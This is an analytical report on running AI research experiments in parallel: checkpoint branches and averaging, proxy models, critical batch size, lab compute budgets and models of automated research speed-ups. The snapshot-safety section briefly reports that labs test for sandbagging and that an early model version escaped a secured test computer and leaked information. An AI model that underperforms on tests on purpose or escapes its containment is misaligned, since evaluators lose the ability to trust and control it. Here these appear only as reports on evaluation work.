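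The branch takes time as well as chips. If its decay lasts a tenth as long as the run so far, a branch from day 60 needs six days on a cluster as large as the main one. The rehearsal then starts on day 66, and every date in the worked example becomes six days later. The decay saves time on average only if it raises the chance of transfer by more than 6/45, or about 13 percentage points.

Averaging checkpoints gives a similar effect without those six days. Suppose the main run saves a checkpoint after each of four stretches of training, and the lab averages the weights of all four. The changes from the first stretch are in every checkpoint, so the average contains all of them. It contains three-quarters of the changes from the second stretch, half of those from the third and a quarter of those from the fourth. Later changes count for less, as they would under a falling learning rate. *WSM*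 (2025) derives how much each checkpoint should count in the average to imitate other decay curves. The imitation is not exact, because under a real decay the later changes would have been computed from slightly different model weights.

*Anytime Pretraining* (2026) tested this kind of averaging on models with 150 and 300 million weights, using up to 32 times the amount of text usually considered the best use of compute for their size. With averaging, constant or slowly falling learning rates gave about the same loss as a well-tuned cosine schedule throughout that range. At that scale, a lab could take a nearly finished model from the run on any day. It could also extend the run if the rehearsal suggests that more pretraining would help, because the end date doesn't have to be set in advance.

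Several branches can also show where the main run is heading. According to *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), the improvement in test loss from fine-tuning closely follows

improvement = aT^b + c

where T is the number of pretraining steps and a, b and c are constants fitted to the data. A lab could fine-tune checkpoints from days 15, 30, 45 and 60 side by side, fit the curve and forecast day 90. The forecast assumes that pretraining continues as before. OLMo 2's score on grade-school problems rose from 24.4% to 64.5% in the first half of mid-training, and a smooth curve through the earlier checkpoints could hardly have predicted that.

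### Unfinished teachers and small stand-ins

In distillation, a smaller model learns to match the predictions of a larger one, the teacher. This doesn't require the teacher's weights, so the two models can have different architectures. Training of the smaller model normally starts only once the teacher is ready.

Meta shortened this wait with Llama 4. It released two models, Scout and Maverick, in April 2025 while their teacher, Behemoth, was still training. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) puts Behemoth at nearly two trillion weights, compared with 400 billion for Maverick. According to *llama 4*, a page of notes on Glenn Lockwood's website, Meta later abandoned Behemoth because it performed poorly. If so, a plan to wait for the finished teacher would have failed. The overlap let Meta release two models, but it doesn't show that an unfinished teacher is as good as a finished one, since Meta released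 no version of Scout or Maverick with a finished teacher for comparison. Lockwood considered Llama 4 a failure overall.

A lab can rehearse post-training on a smaller finished model instead of a snapshot of the large one. The small model can go through every stage, including the mid-training and final decay that the snapshot lacks, but only the snapshot is the right size. A recipe that works on both is more likely to work on the final model, and the lab can run the two rehearsals at the same time. The Olmo 3 team had developed its recipe on smaller models, and could have saved at most the nine days of post-training by also rehearsing on a snapshot of the large one.

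### Testing snapshots for safety

Some evaluation work can also start before training ends. Suppose a lab needs 20 days to write and debug its tests and five days to run them. If it develops the tests using an earlier snapshot of the model, only the five days of running them have to come after training.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes a wide range of safety tests. The company ran some of them on several snapshots from different points in training, including versions without the usual safety training, as well as on the final candidate. It also looked for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Zvi Mowshowitz's review, *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's description of how it randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from tests of dangerous abilities, run on models that included two partly trained snapshots and the final one.

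Pooling snapshots gives a lab more evidence about a training run, but the results may not apply equally to every model in the pool. For example, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited set of partners in April 2026 and reported that the most serious incidents during the model's internal use all involved earlier versions, before the last changes to its training. In one, an early version got out of a secured test computer and leaked information.

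The absence of such incidents in the final version is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than a direct comparison, because early versions may have been used for longer or on harder tasks and so had more chances to misbehave. The incidents still came early enough for Anthropic to change the training, whereas a lab that tested only the finished model would have had to retrain it.

A clean test result on a snapshot is limited evidence that the final model is safe, because later training stages teach the model new abilities and habits. The snapshot may pass a test of dangerous skills only because it hasn't acquired them yet. A lab can reuse the test questions, graders and list of known problems from day 60, but it has to rerun the tests on the weights it intends to release.

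## How a fixed compute budget limits parallel experiments

In most of the examples so far, the lab could rent more chips whenever it wanted to run more experiments. With a fixed number of chips, every extra experiment slows the others down. If a single run can use the whole cluster efficiently, running several side by side is no faster than running them one after another, and is usually slower.

### Sharing one cluster

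Suppose testing one of the ten possible fixes for a broken training run takes the lab's whole cluster a day. Testing all ten at once gives each a tenth of the chips, so each takes ten days and the lab has no results until day ten. Testing them one at a time gives a result every day, so nine of the ten results arrive sooner and the last still arrives on day ten.

A lab that tests the fixes one at a time can also stop at the first success. If each fix has a one-in-five chance of working, this takes 4.5 days on average, while testing them all in parallel always takes ten. In Scherer's trade-off, a lab spent more money to save time. Here, running the tests in parallel uses more compute and more time, and the lab can't use one result to choose the next fix.

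Suppose k experiments each need W chip-days on a cluster of C chips. In series, the first finishes after W/C days, the second after 2W/C, and the last after kW/C, while in parallel they all finish after kW/C. This holds only if a run on all C chips goes k times as fast as a run on C/k of them, which isn't true on a large enough cluster.

### How many chips one run can use

Beyond some number of chips, splitting the same batch across more of them saves no time. The lab can use a larger batch instead, but this shortens the run only if training then needs fewer steps.

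Larger batches reduce the number of training steps, but only up to a point. The gradient from one batch estimates the direction that would lower the loss on all the data. This estimate is noisy when the batch is small, and doubling the batch nearly halves the number of steps. A very large batch already gives an accurate estimate, so adding more data to each step barely helps.

McCandlish, Kaplan and colleagues (2018), then at OpenAI, described the trade-off in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*. To reach a given loss with batch size B, a run needs

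steps = S × (1 + B_crit / B)

data = E × (1 + B / B_crit)

where S is the smallest possible number of steps, E is the smallest possible amount of data, and B_crit = E/S is the critical batch size. At the critical batch size, the run takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum data. At ten times that size, it takes only 1.1 times the minimum steps but 11 times the minimum data. McCandlish and colleagues found critical batches of tens of thousands of images for image recognition and millions of examples for agents playing the video game Dota 2.

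The first formula also tells a lab when to run experiments side by side. Suppose the cluster can process c critical batches per step, however the lab divides it, and every step takes the same time. Let one unit of time be the length of the fastest possible run. Then k runs take

in series: k × (1 + 1/c) = k + k/c

in parallel: 1 + k/c

Parallel runs therefore always save k − 1 units. On a small cluster this is a tiny part of the total, and on a large one it is most of it. For ten runs:

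| Critical batches the cluster can process per step | First result, in series | All ten, in series | All ten at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 110 | 101 |
| 1 | 2 | 20 | 11 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 | 2 |

A lab that can stop at the first success needs a larger cluster before parallel runs are worthwhile. With the ten fixes, testing them one at a time is faster on average until the cluster can process about 1.6 critical batches per step.

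Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained language models with 85 million to 1.2 billion weights. They found that the critical batch size depended little on the number of weights but grew roughly with the square root of the amount of training data. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured the critical batch size during training by branching from checkpoints of OLMo models. It started near zero, rose quickly and then levelled off. By enlarging the batch as training went on, they trained a one-billion-weight model to a slightly lower loss in 43% fewer steps.

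If the critical batch size grows with the square root of the amount of data, so does the number of steps. A run on 100 times as much data can use batches ten times as large, but it needs ten times as many steps. Large runs can use more chips than small ones, but they take longer, however many chips the lab has.

### A hundred small runs for the price of one

Labs fit more experiments into a fixed compute budget mainly by making each one smaller. A proxy model with a tenth of the weights, trained on a tenth of the data, takes about 1% of the compute, so a lab can run about 100 of them with the compute needed for one full-size run.

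By the square-root rule, such a proxy has a critical batch about 3.2 times smaller than the full-size run's and needs about 3.2 times fewer steps. Each step takes about 32 times less work, because both the batch and the model are smaller. If a step takes the same time at both sizes, the lab can run about 32 proxies at once on the chips that one full-size run would occupy, and complete three such rounds in the time that run would take.

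A full tree of 31 runs covers five yes-or-no steps, so three rounds of proxy runs could cover 15 steps in the time of one large experiment. A proxy leaves room for more branches and also finishes sooner.

Proxies work best when researchers know how a setting should change with model size. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Greg Yang and colleagues worked out how to scale initial weights and learning rates so that the best settings stay nearly the same as a network gets wider. They tuned a model with 40 million weights and used its settings to train one with 6.7 billion. The larger model did better than the published GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took 7% as much compute as pretraining the larger model once.

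Some researchers Forethought interviewed said that small experiments were already standard practice, and that writing the code for them often took more effort than running them. One suggested choosing the smallest size that gives most of the information. That size may be large. According to the Chinese news item *18个月前整个OpenAI的算力，如今只够训练一次*, from 华尔街见闻, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman said that the checks before one large training run now take as much compute as training a whole model did 18 months earlier.

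### Findings that change with size

An experiment that uses little compute is useful only if its result also holds for the large model, and for some methods it doesn't. One of Forethought's interviewees suggested that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, might not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2, although it works on GPT-3 and GPT-4. If so, a lab that tested it only on the smaller models would have dropped it.

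More often, a method helps at every size but helps large models more. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues studied this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). An earlier estimate was that better methods had reduced the compute needed for a given result 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested well-known innovations on small models and could explain less than a tenfold gain. From the literature, they estimated that innovations they hadn't tested added less than another factor of ten.

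They then trained models of several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older recurrent network, grew with compute. The combined gains from this and the other innovations came to about 6,930-fold when extrapolated to large models, but only about 155-fold at about 10^18 operations, a tiny run by today's standards. Most of the other innovations they tested helped about equally at every size. Researchers can therefore use small runs to assess most changes fairly, but they may greatly underestimate the few that matter most.

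How much small experiments understate a method's benefit depends on how much smaller they are than the full-size run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a method that multiplies efficiency by 1.1 at 10^20 operations and by 4 at 10^25. If the multiplier grows by the same factor with each tenfold increase in compute, it is about 2.4 at 10^23 operations, which is 1% of the larger run. A lab would easily notice a 2.4-fold gain, but it could mistake the 1.1-fold gain at 10^20 for noise.

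Davidson argues that such methods only slightly distort companies' estimates of their own progress, because companies probably compare models every few months, and compute may grow only about threefold in that time. That argument is reasonable for comparing one model with the next, but it gives little reason to expect slight distortion with proxies, which may be a hundred or a million times smaller than the model they stand for.

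The same caution applies to *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026), which combined training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025 in runs of up to 10^19 operations. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better models made it only 3.7 times as efficient. If the benefits of some architectures grow with compute, the balance may be different in a run ten million times as large.

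A gain found on a small model can also shrink on a larger one. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared several carefully tuned optimizers. Muon and similar optimizers were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, the usual version of Adam, at 100 million weights, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Moonshot AI reported a much larger, twofold saving for Muon, and differences in tuning may explain part of the gap. In the NanoGPT speedrun, by contrast, improvements developed on a model with 124 million weights gave nearly the same gains at 1.5 billion.

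In an experiment tree, knowing which option wins matters more than knowing the size of the gain. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested whether small models can predict the winner by training models on 25 datasets. When they ranked the datasets using models with 150 million weights, about 80% of the pairwise comparisons agreed with the results at one billion weights. The smaller runs took roughly 2% of the compute. Fitting curves to several small sizes and extrapolating, a common way to account for changes with scale, did no better than ranking at one size for the same compute.

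An 80% success rate is good for one decision but not for a long chain. If errors are independent, five decisions in a row are all correct only 33% of the time, and 15 are all correct 3.5% of the time. These figures overstate the harm, because most errors probably occur between datasets that are almost equally good, where a wrong choice does little harm. Still, a lab that makes 15 decisions in a row using proxies shouldn't assume it has made the same choices it would have made with full-size runs.

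Better proxies can reduce the errors. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Jiachen Wang and colleagues (2025) found that small changes to the training settings could flip the rankings of datasets. As with architectures, a single learning rate suits some datasets better than others. Training the proxies at a very low learning rate gave rankings much closer to those from large models tuned separately for each dataset.

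A lab can also check its proxies in stages. It might test 100 ideas at 1% of full size, the best ten at 10%, and the winner at full size. Each stage takes as much compute as one full-size run, so the search takes the compute of three full-size runs instead of 100. This resembles successive halving, except that the surviving ideas get larger models as well as more training. Testing in stages adds two rounds of waiting, and an idea that works only at full size will still drop out in the first stage.

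### What company budgets can hold

AI companies already spend most of their research compute on work other than the final training of released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the shares for three companies:

| Company | Period | R&D compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
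| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never released. These are shares of spending, and a dollar spent on experiments usually buys less computation because chips sit idle between runs and after crashes.

The rest of OpenAI's compute budget was about 9.4 times the cost of its final runs. Even if the company had spent all of it on full-size experiments, it could have run only about nine alternatives for each final run. That is enough to cover every branch of a tree with three yes-or-no steps, but not four.

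Budgets have grown quickly since then. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running its models for customers. According to its stock-market filing, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third of that went to serving customers. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You) puts third-quarter spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion, or close to $40 billion a year. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute spending in 2026, according to Epoch AI.

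Single training runs have not grown to match. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and a co-author of the 2018 work on batch size, gave figures in December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations, and many used considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the figure includes post-training. Anthropic's largest models may have used more.

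Kaplan also called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The two statements are consistent if the compute goes mainly to many runs instead of one enormous run. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) explains Kaplan's view this way, citing experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

To estimate how many near-frontier experiments such a budget could hold, start with the price of a run of 10^26 operations. Denain and Wu use the formula

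cost = operations / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

An H100 chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second. If training achieves 25% of that speed, a run of about 10^26 operations takes 112 million chip-hours, or 47 days on 100,000 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $225 million. Denain and Wu's ranges for pretraining, 15% to 35% utilisation and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, give costs from $120 million to $560 million. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, so a run with a lot of it would cost more.

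Now suppose that Anthropic spends $40 billion a year and that 60% of it goes to R&D. The 60% is a guess that fits the filing. That $24 billion would rent about 1.4 million H100s all year, enough for about 14 runs of 10^26 operations at a time if the company did nothing else with them. The table shows how many smaller runs would fit if each also lasted 47 days, on proportionally fewer chips:

| Operations per run | Cost per run | Runs at one time | Yes-or-no steps in a full tree |
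|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | $225 million | 14 | 3 |
| 10^25 | $22 million | 137 | 7 |
| 10^24 | $2.2 million | 1,370 | 10 |

At Denain and Wu's highest and lowest costs, the budget would cover between five and 26 of the largest runs, which changes the depth of the tree by only one step either way. If spending had stayed at the rate of the first half of 2026, the budget would cover about six.

All these figures are too high for real experiments because the same chips also have to produce synthetic data, train the final models and run many smaller tests. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's R&D compute in one week, and AI-driven research about 12%. If the company set aside a fifth of its R&D compute for near-frontier experiments, it could run about three at a time, just enough for one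 experiment and both of its possible follow-ups.

One run probably can't use all 1.4 million chips efficiently, because of the critical batch size and the time chips spend exchanging data. If it could, there would be no reason to run 14 side by side. The company could do them one at a time, at about three and a half days each, and finish in the same 47 days while using each result to choose the next run.

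You's figures imply that Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year. If the share spent on research and the size of a near-frontier run stayed the same, each year of that growth would add two yes-or-no steps to the tree of experiments the company could run at once.

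## How much parallel experiments could speed up automated AI research

Once AI systems do the research, the number of researchers could grow far faster than a lab's compute, because the chips used to train a model can then run a huge number of copies of it. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimate that these copies could do as much thinking as millions of leading human researchers. The resulting speedup in progress would depend partly on how much of the work has to happen in sequence.

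### A ceiling on useful parallel work

Economists usually assume that each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same factor. To allow for duplicated work, they can raise the number of researchers to a power below one. With a power of 0.4, which is a harsh penalty, 50 times as many researchers speed up the work only 4.8 times. But the formula has no upper limit, so a million times as many researchers would speed it up about 250 times.

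Trammell argues that at any given time there must be a limit to how fast research can go, however many researchers are added. For example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would help by letting them test many changes in parallel. Trammell calls such aids "parallelization technology" and includes the software that coordinates teams of AI agents. In his model, the pace of research is set by either the supply of researchers and equipment or the technology for dividing up their work, whichever is scarcer.

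Serial depth is one reason for the ceiling, because even a large increase in compute lets a lab speculate only a few steps further ahead. Coordination is the other, because a million agents are useful only if they make different plans, learn from one another's results and combine what they find. Copies of one model tend to share biases, and Trammell suggests a hundred Einsteins might have developed quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

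The effect of automation then depends on how quickly the ceiling rises:

| How quickly the ceiling rises | Progress once AI does the research |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as the research effort | The usual models still apply, including any explosion they predict |
| More slowly than the research effort, but faster than technology overall | Progress still explodes, but later |
| Only fast enough for steady exponential growth | Growth may be faster than before, but doesn't keep accelerating |

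Trammell doesn't say which case is most likely. He expects a large one-time jump when AI systems replace human researchers, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and read one another's experiment logs at once. If agents could also share memories directly, coordination might no longer be much of a problem, and serial depth would become the main limit.

Davidson has criticised the model. One of its supporters thinks his criticisms hold for predictions of when rapid progress will begin, but not for predictions of how fast it will be.

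### Getting more research from the same chips

Eth and Davidson asked what would happen if AI systems did all the research and the number of chips stayed fixed. The lab could run only a limited number of experiments in parallel, and training each new generation of models could take months. Eth and Davidson thought the AI systems could probably find ways around both limits.

More efficient algorithms would let the lab run more experiments on the same chips. The lab could also use smaller experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. With almost unlimited labour, it could check every experiment for bugs before starting it, choose the most informative ones, and watch each run and stop it once the answer was clear. Researchers could also do more work on prompts and fine-tuning, which usually need little compute.

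Training runs could get shorter in a similar way. Suppose a run takes two months and better algorithms make training 30 times as efficient. The lab could use a factor of three to shorten the run to 20 days and the remaining factor of ten to train a larger model. If the first run takes 60 days and each later one is 20% shorter, all the runs together take at most

60 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + …) = 60 / 0.2 = 300 days

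no matter how many there are. This is why Eth and Davidson think training time would delay very rapid progress without preventing it. The argument assumes that saved compute becomes saved time. A run that already uses as many chips as it can gets shorter only if it needs fewer steps or each step takes less time.

They also admit that fixed compute could slow research considerably. In the past, each generation of larger computers let researchers try previously impractical methods, and a lab with fixed compute would lose that source of easy improvements. Their main measure is how many times AI software doubles in capability each time total research doubles. Progress keeps accelerating if this number is above one and slows down if it is below. They estimated it at 1 to 4 from past data, but reduced this to between 0.5 and 2 for a lab with a fixed number of chips.

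### How scarce compute limits the gain from more labour

Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, examined the same problem with a formula that economists use for factories. Let L be the amount of research labour and K the amount of compute, both relative to today. If they are equally important at the start,

speed of progress = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

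The number ρ measures how well labour and compute can replace each other. If ρ is negative, progress with fixed compute has a maximum speed of 2^(−1/ρ), even with infinite labour. The last column below applies the formula to 900 times as much labour, the amount in Forethought's interviews.

| ρ | Maximum speed | Speed with 900 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 6 | 5 |
| −0.2 | 32 | 10 |
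| −0.15 | 102 | 13 |
| 0 | No limit | 30 |

Estimates of ρ from other parts of the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15. Epoch AI used −0.4, a figure from American manufacturing, to argue that a shortage of compute would soon stop any acceleration that came only from software. Davidson thinks ρ is between −0.2 and 0 for AI research. The factory studies mostly covered cases in which the ratio of workers to machines changed about twofold, whereas AI could increase research labour by a factor of thousands. The studies also measured the effect of adding workers, but AI researchers could become smarter and faster too. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a lab were as good as its best employee.

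His other main argument is that a maximum speed below 10 seems implausible, given how much unlimited labour could improve experiments. But this is a judgement about the quantity in dispute, so people who expect experiments to be a severe bottleneck have little reason to accept it.

One commenter found a more serious problem with the formula. If the starting point is an AI company with today's chips and a single slow programmer, the formula with the same value of ρ predicts that billions of brilliant researchers could make its work only a few times faster. Real companies already work far faster than that programmer could. The formula also predicts that a company whose only computer was a person with an abacus would gain little from modern chips. The result therefore depends on whether labour or compute is scarcer today, which nobody has measured well.

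Davidson agreed that this was a strong objection to the simple formula, but thought it was weaker if K stands for the number of near-frontier experiments, such as those using 1% of the largest training run's compute. Davidson's post had already argued that these experiments can't be essential. Over the previous decade, the largest runs had grown faster than the world's supply of compute, so the world could run fewer of these experiments, yet progress hadn't slowed.

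That trend may have reversed at Anthropic, where single training runs seem to have grown more slowly than spending on compute. The company can probably run more near-frontier experiments than before, and its progress has accelerated. Other things changed at the same time, so this doesn't prove that large experiments are essential, but it does make the past decade weaker evidence that they aren't.

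Davidson gave a 10–40% chance that better software alone could be worth a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year.

### What five researchers expected

The researchers Forethought interviewed disagreed about whether smaller experiments could relieve the shortage of compute. The table gives their answers about overall progress as speed-ups. The last column shows how much faster they thought the experimental part of a project would go if AI researchers used smaller experiments wherever possible.

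| Researcher | Next 3–5 years of progress | Next 10 years or more | Effect of smaller experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5× | 2–3× | 5% |
| 2 | 3.3× | No estimate | Larger than the 1.5–2× from removing bugs |
| 3 | No estimate | 20× | 10× |
| 4 | 10× | 2.5–3.3× | "Massively" faster |
| 5 | 3× | 5–10× | 15–20% |

The highest estimate in the reported range of 2 to 20 came from one person, who was also the most optimistic about small experiments. Forethought asked the researchers to assume that compute would keep growing at its usual rate and that the digital workers would have their own chips. A lab that had to run the workers on chips taken from its experiments would gain less.

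Economists' penalty for duplicated work would also lower these estimates, because the scenario had 30 times as many workers, each 30 times as fast. If the number of workers is raised to the power of 0.4, 30 copies count as 3.9, so the 900-fold increase in labour shrinks to 117-fold. At ρ = −0.2, progress would then be about six times as fast instead of ten. A single copy thinking 30 times faster would already make progress four times as fast, so the other 29 copies would add relatively little. One interviewee also worried that it might be "really hard to divide up the work between them".

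### Thinking in place of testing

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect waiting for experiments to matter much less for a very intelligent AI. In *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they accept that a mind thinking a thousand times faster wouldn't necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster. But they argue that such a mind would notice the wait and work to shorten it.

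Sometimes the AI could find the answer in existing data and skip the experiment. It could also replace one slow, reliable test with many quick, unreliable ones in parallel, or change many things in one complicated test and work out each one's effect afterwards. If it still couldn't decide between ten possibilities, it might build something that works in all ten cases. The website gives the example of GPS satellites, which carried one clock program based on Einstein's theory and another that ignored it. This is similar to preparing for both possible results of an experiment before it finishes.

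These methods all exist, and factorial designs already separate the effects of changes made together, but the examples don't establish how often such methods would work in AI research. Many quick tests can average out random errors, but not an error they all share. If a method helps only large models, researchers would see no benefit in a thousand small runs and would probably drop it. A smarter researcher might predict such exceptions from theory, but so far AI researchers have had to discover most of them by training larger models.

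### Whether past improvements depended on one another

Part of this dispute is about whether past improvements depended on one another, which researchers could measure. In his full paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, Trammell suggests measuring this using the history of the NanoGPT speedrun. If each improvement works equally well without the others, people could have found them at the same time. If the improvements strongly reinforce one another, people probably had to find them in sequence.

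A simple first test would be to add each improvement, on its own, to the original program. Suppose three changes were made in sequence and each made training 1.5 times as fast, for a total speedup of about 3.4 times. If each also gives 1.5 times when added alone to the original, the three are separable. If they give only 1.5, 1.1 and 1.0 times, the product is 1.65, and the rest of the gain came from combining them. The product can also be larger than 3.4, which would mean the changes overlap, perhaps because two of them fix the same problem. People could have found overlapping changes in parallel, but keeping them all would have given a smaller speedup than the product.

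Testing the changes separately and in pairs would not be expensive. The original program took 45 minutes on eight H100s, or six chip-hours, so testing all 77 changes separately would take about 460 chip-hours and cost less than $1,000 at $2 per chip-hour. Testing all 2,926 pairs would cost about $35,000. Repeating runs to average out luck would add to this. Some changes wouldn't run without the earlier code they modify, but those failures would show that the changes depend on that code.

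No results from this test seem to be public yet. The closest substitute is METR's April 2026 analysis of the 77 records that 36 contributors had set on the contest's main track. The records had cut training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. With help from Claude Code, METR sorted them by how original each idea was. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted ideas 3.0 times and ideas invented for the contest 1.6 times. Multiplied together, these factors roughly equal the total speed-up.

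Most of the speed-up therefore came from ideas that already existed in some form elsewhere. A team with enough chips could have tested many of them in the first week, which suggests that the contest took more rounds than it needed. But not all the ideas were available at the start. One record made training 30% faster by using FlexAttention, which was newly released software. Another combined word-pair embeddings, based on a 2017 idea, with recent work from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In such cases, the contestants had to wait for other people's research, which had its own sequence of steps.

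METR also rated how obvious each idea was. The simpler ideas sped up training by a factor of about 21, and the deeper ones by a further factor of 1.5, for a total of 31. But a simple idea can still depend on earlier work. Halving the limit on a model's output scores takes little insight, but the best limit may change whenever the model changes. Muon came early, as the third record, but improvements to it still had to come after that.

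The list of records leaves out failed attempts, which might be the best evidence that improvements depend on earlier ones. Prime Intellect's agents set some records with changes they had rejected under an earlier recipe, so those gains depended on earlier changes. But each of Primer's two main changes to the Transformer worked without the other. Even improvements that work separately may have had to be discovered in order, if one result gave somebody the idea for the next, and rerunning the code wouldn't reveal that.

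### Larger groups of agents on one problem

Trammell also proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, for the same amount of time. At some size, additional agents would mostly repeat one another's work or get in the way. Researchers could then improve the coordination software and measure how much that size increases.

Progress also slows as the easy improvements run out, which makes it hard to tell how much is lost by working in parallel. One way to separate the two effects is to compare ten agents working for one day with one agent working for ten days. Both use ten agent-days and draw on the same supply of ideas, so if the ten agents make less progress, the difference is the progress lost by working in parallel.

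Two studies have made related comparisons on other problems. In Hambardzumyan and colleagues' tests, eight agents working for three hours did slightly better than one working for a day, so working in parallel didn't visibly hurt results at that size. Wang and colleagues found that ten teams of ten did better than a single team of 100. Neither study measured how the useful team size changes with better coordination, which determines which of Trammell's three cases applies.

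### The speed-up at Anthropic

METR's measurements at Anthropic cover automated research as a whole. METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they estimated that Anthropic's models had improved on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

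The figure depends on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other companies' models gave 1.4 times. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so METR could not publish it.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, roughly estimates how much AI must be helping researchers, but doesn't isolate the effect of parallel experiments. Training compute also contributes to progress, so doubling the overall pace would require software to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and experiment compute are equally important to software, and only labour increases, labour has to rise by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Cotra raises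 this to about ten times because ideas have become harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12 times.

Cotra compares this to giving each researcher ten days of work for every day that passes, which is different from giving each one ten assistants. With those extra days, the lab could have sped up without running more experiments at once. If thinking and coding used to take half the time of each round, doing them ten times faster would make each round 1.8 times as fast, or 3.1 times as fast if they used to take three-quarters of the time. Cotra's estimate for software falls mostly within that range, so faster preparation between rounds could explain the whole speed-up.

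More experiments at once are another possible explanation. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments. He uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If labour and compute increase by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the acceleration and compute for 45%. Applying this split to the 80% that METR attributed to AI gives 44% for AI's labour and 36% for the extra compute. Parallel experiments may account for only part of the 36%, since Anthropic could also have used the extra compute for larger experiments or synthetic data. The calculation also assumes that Anthropic expanded its research compute by as much as the formula implies it should.

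Some employees seem to be running more experiments at once. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, reports that one researcher said Claude let people try many more experiments at the same time. Another said they could "spam 10 ideas" and see which worked. These secondhand anecdotes describe people trying more things at once, but they don't show that any project needed fewer rounds of experiments.

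According to Lorica, METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. If Trammell's ceiling exists, Anthropic may still be well below it, or may be raising it as its agents learn to work together. The company's experiment logs could help distinguish these possibilities. If they record when each run started and which earlier results the researchers used to choose it, an evaluator could count the rounds of experiments in similar projects from 2024 and 2026. Fewer rounds would be direct evidence that parallel experiments had removed sequential steps, while the same number of rounds in less time would point to faster preparation or shorter runs.
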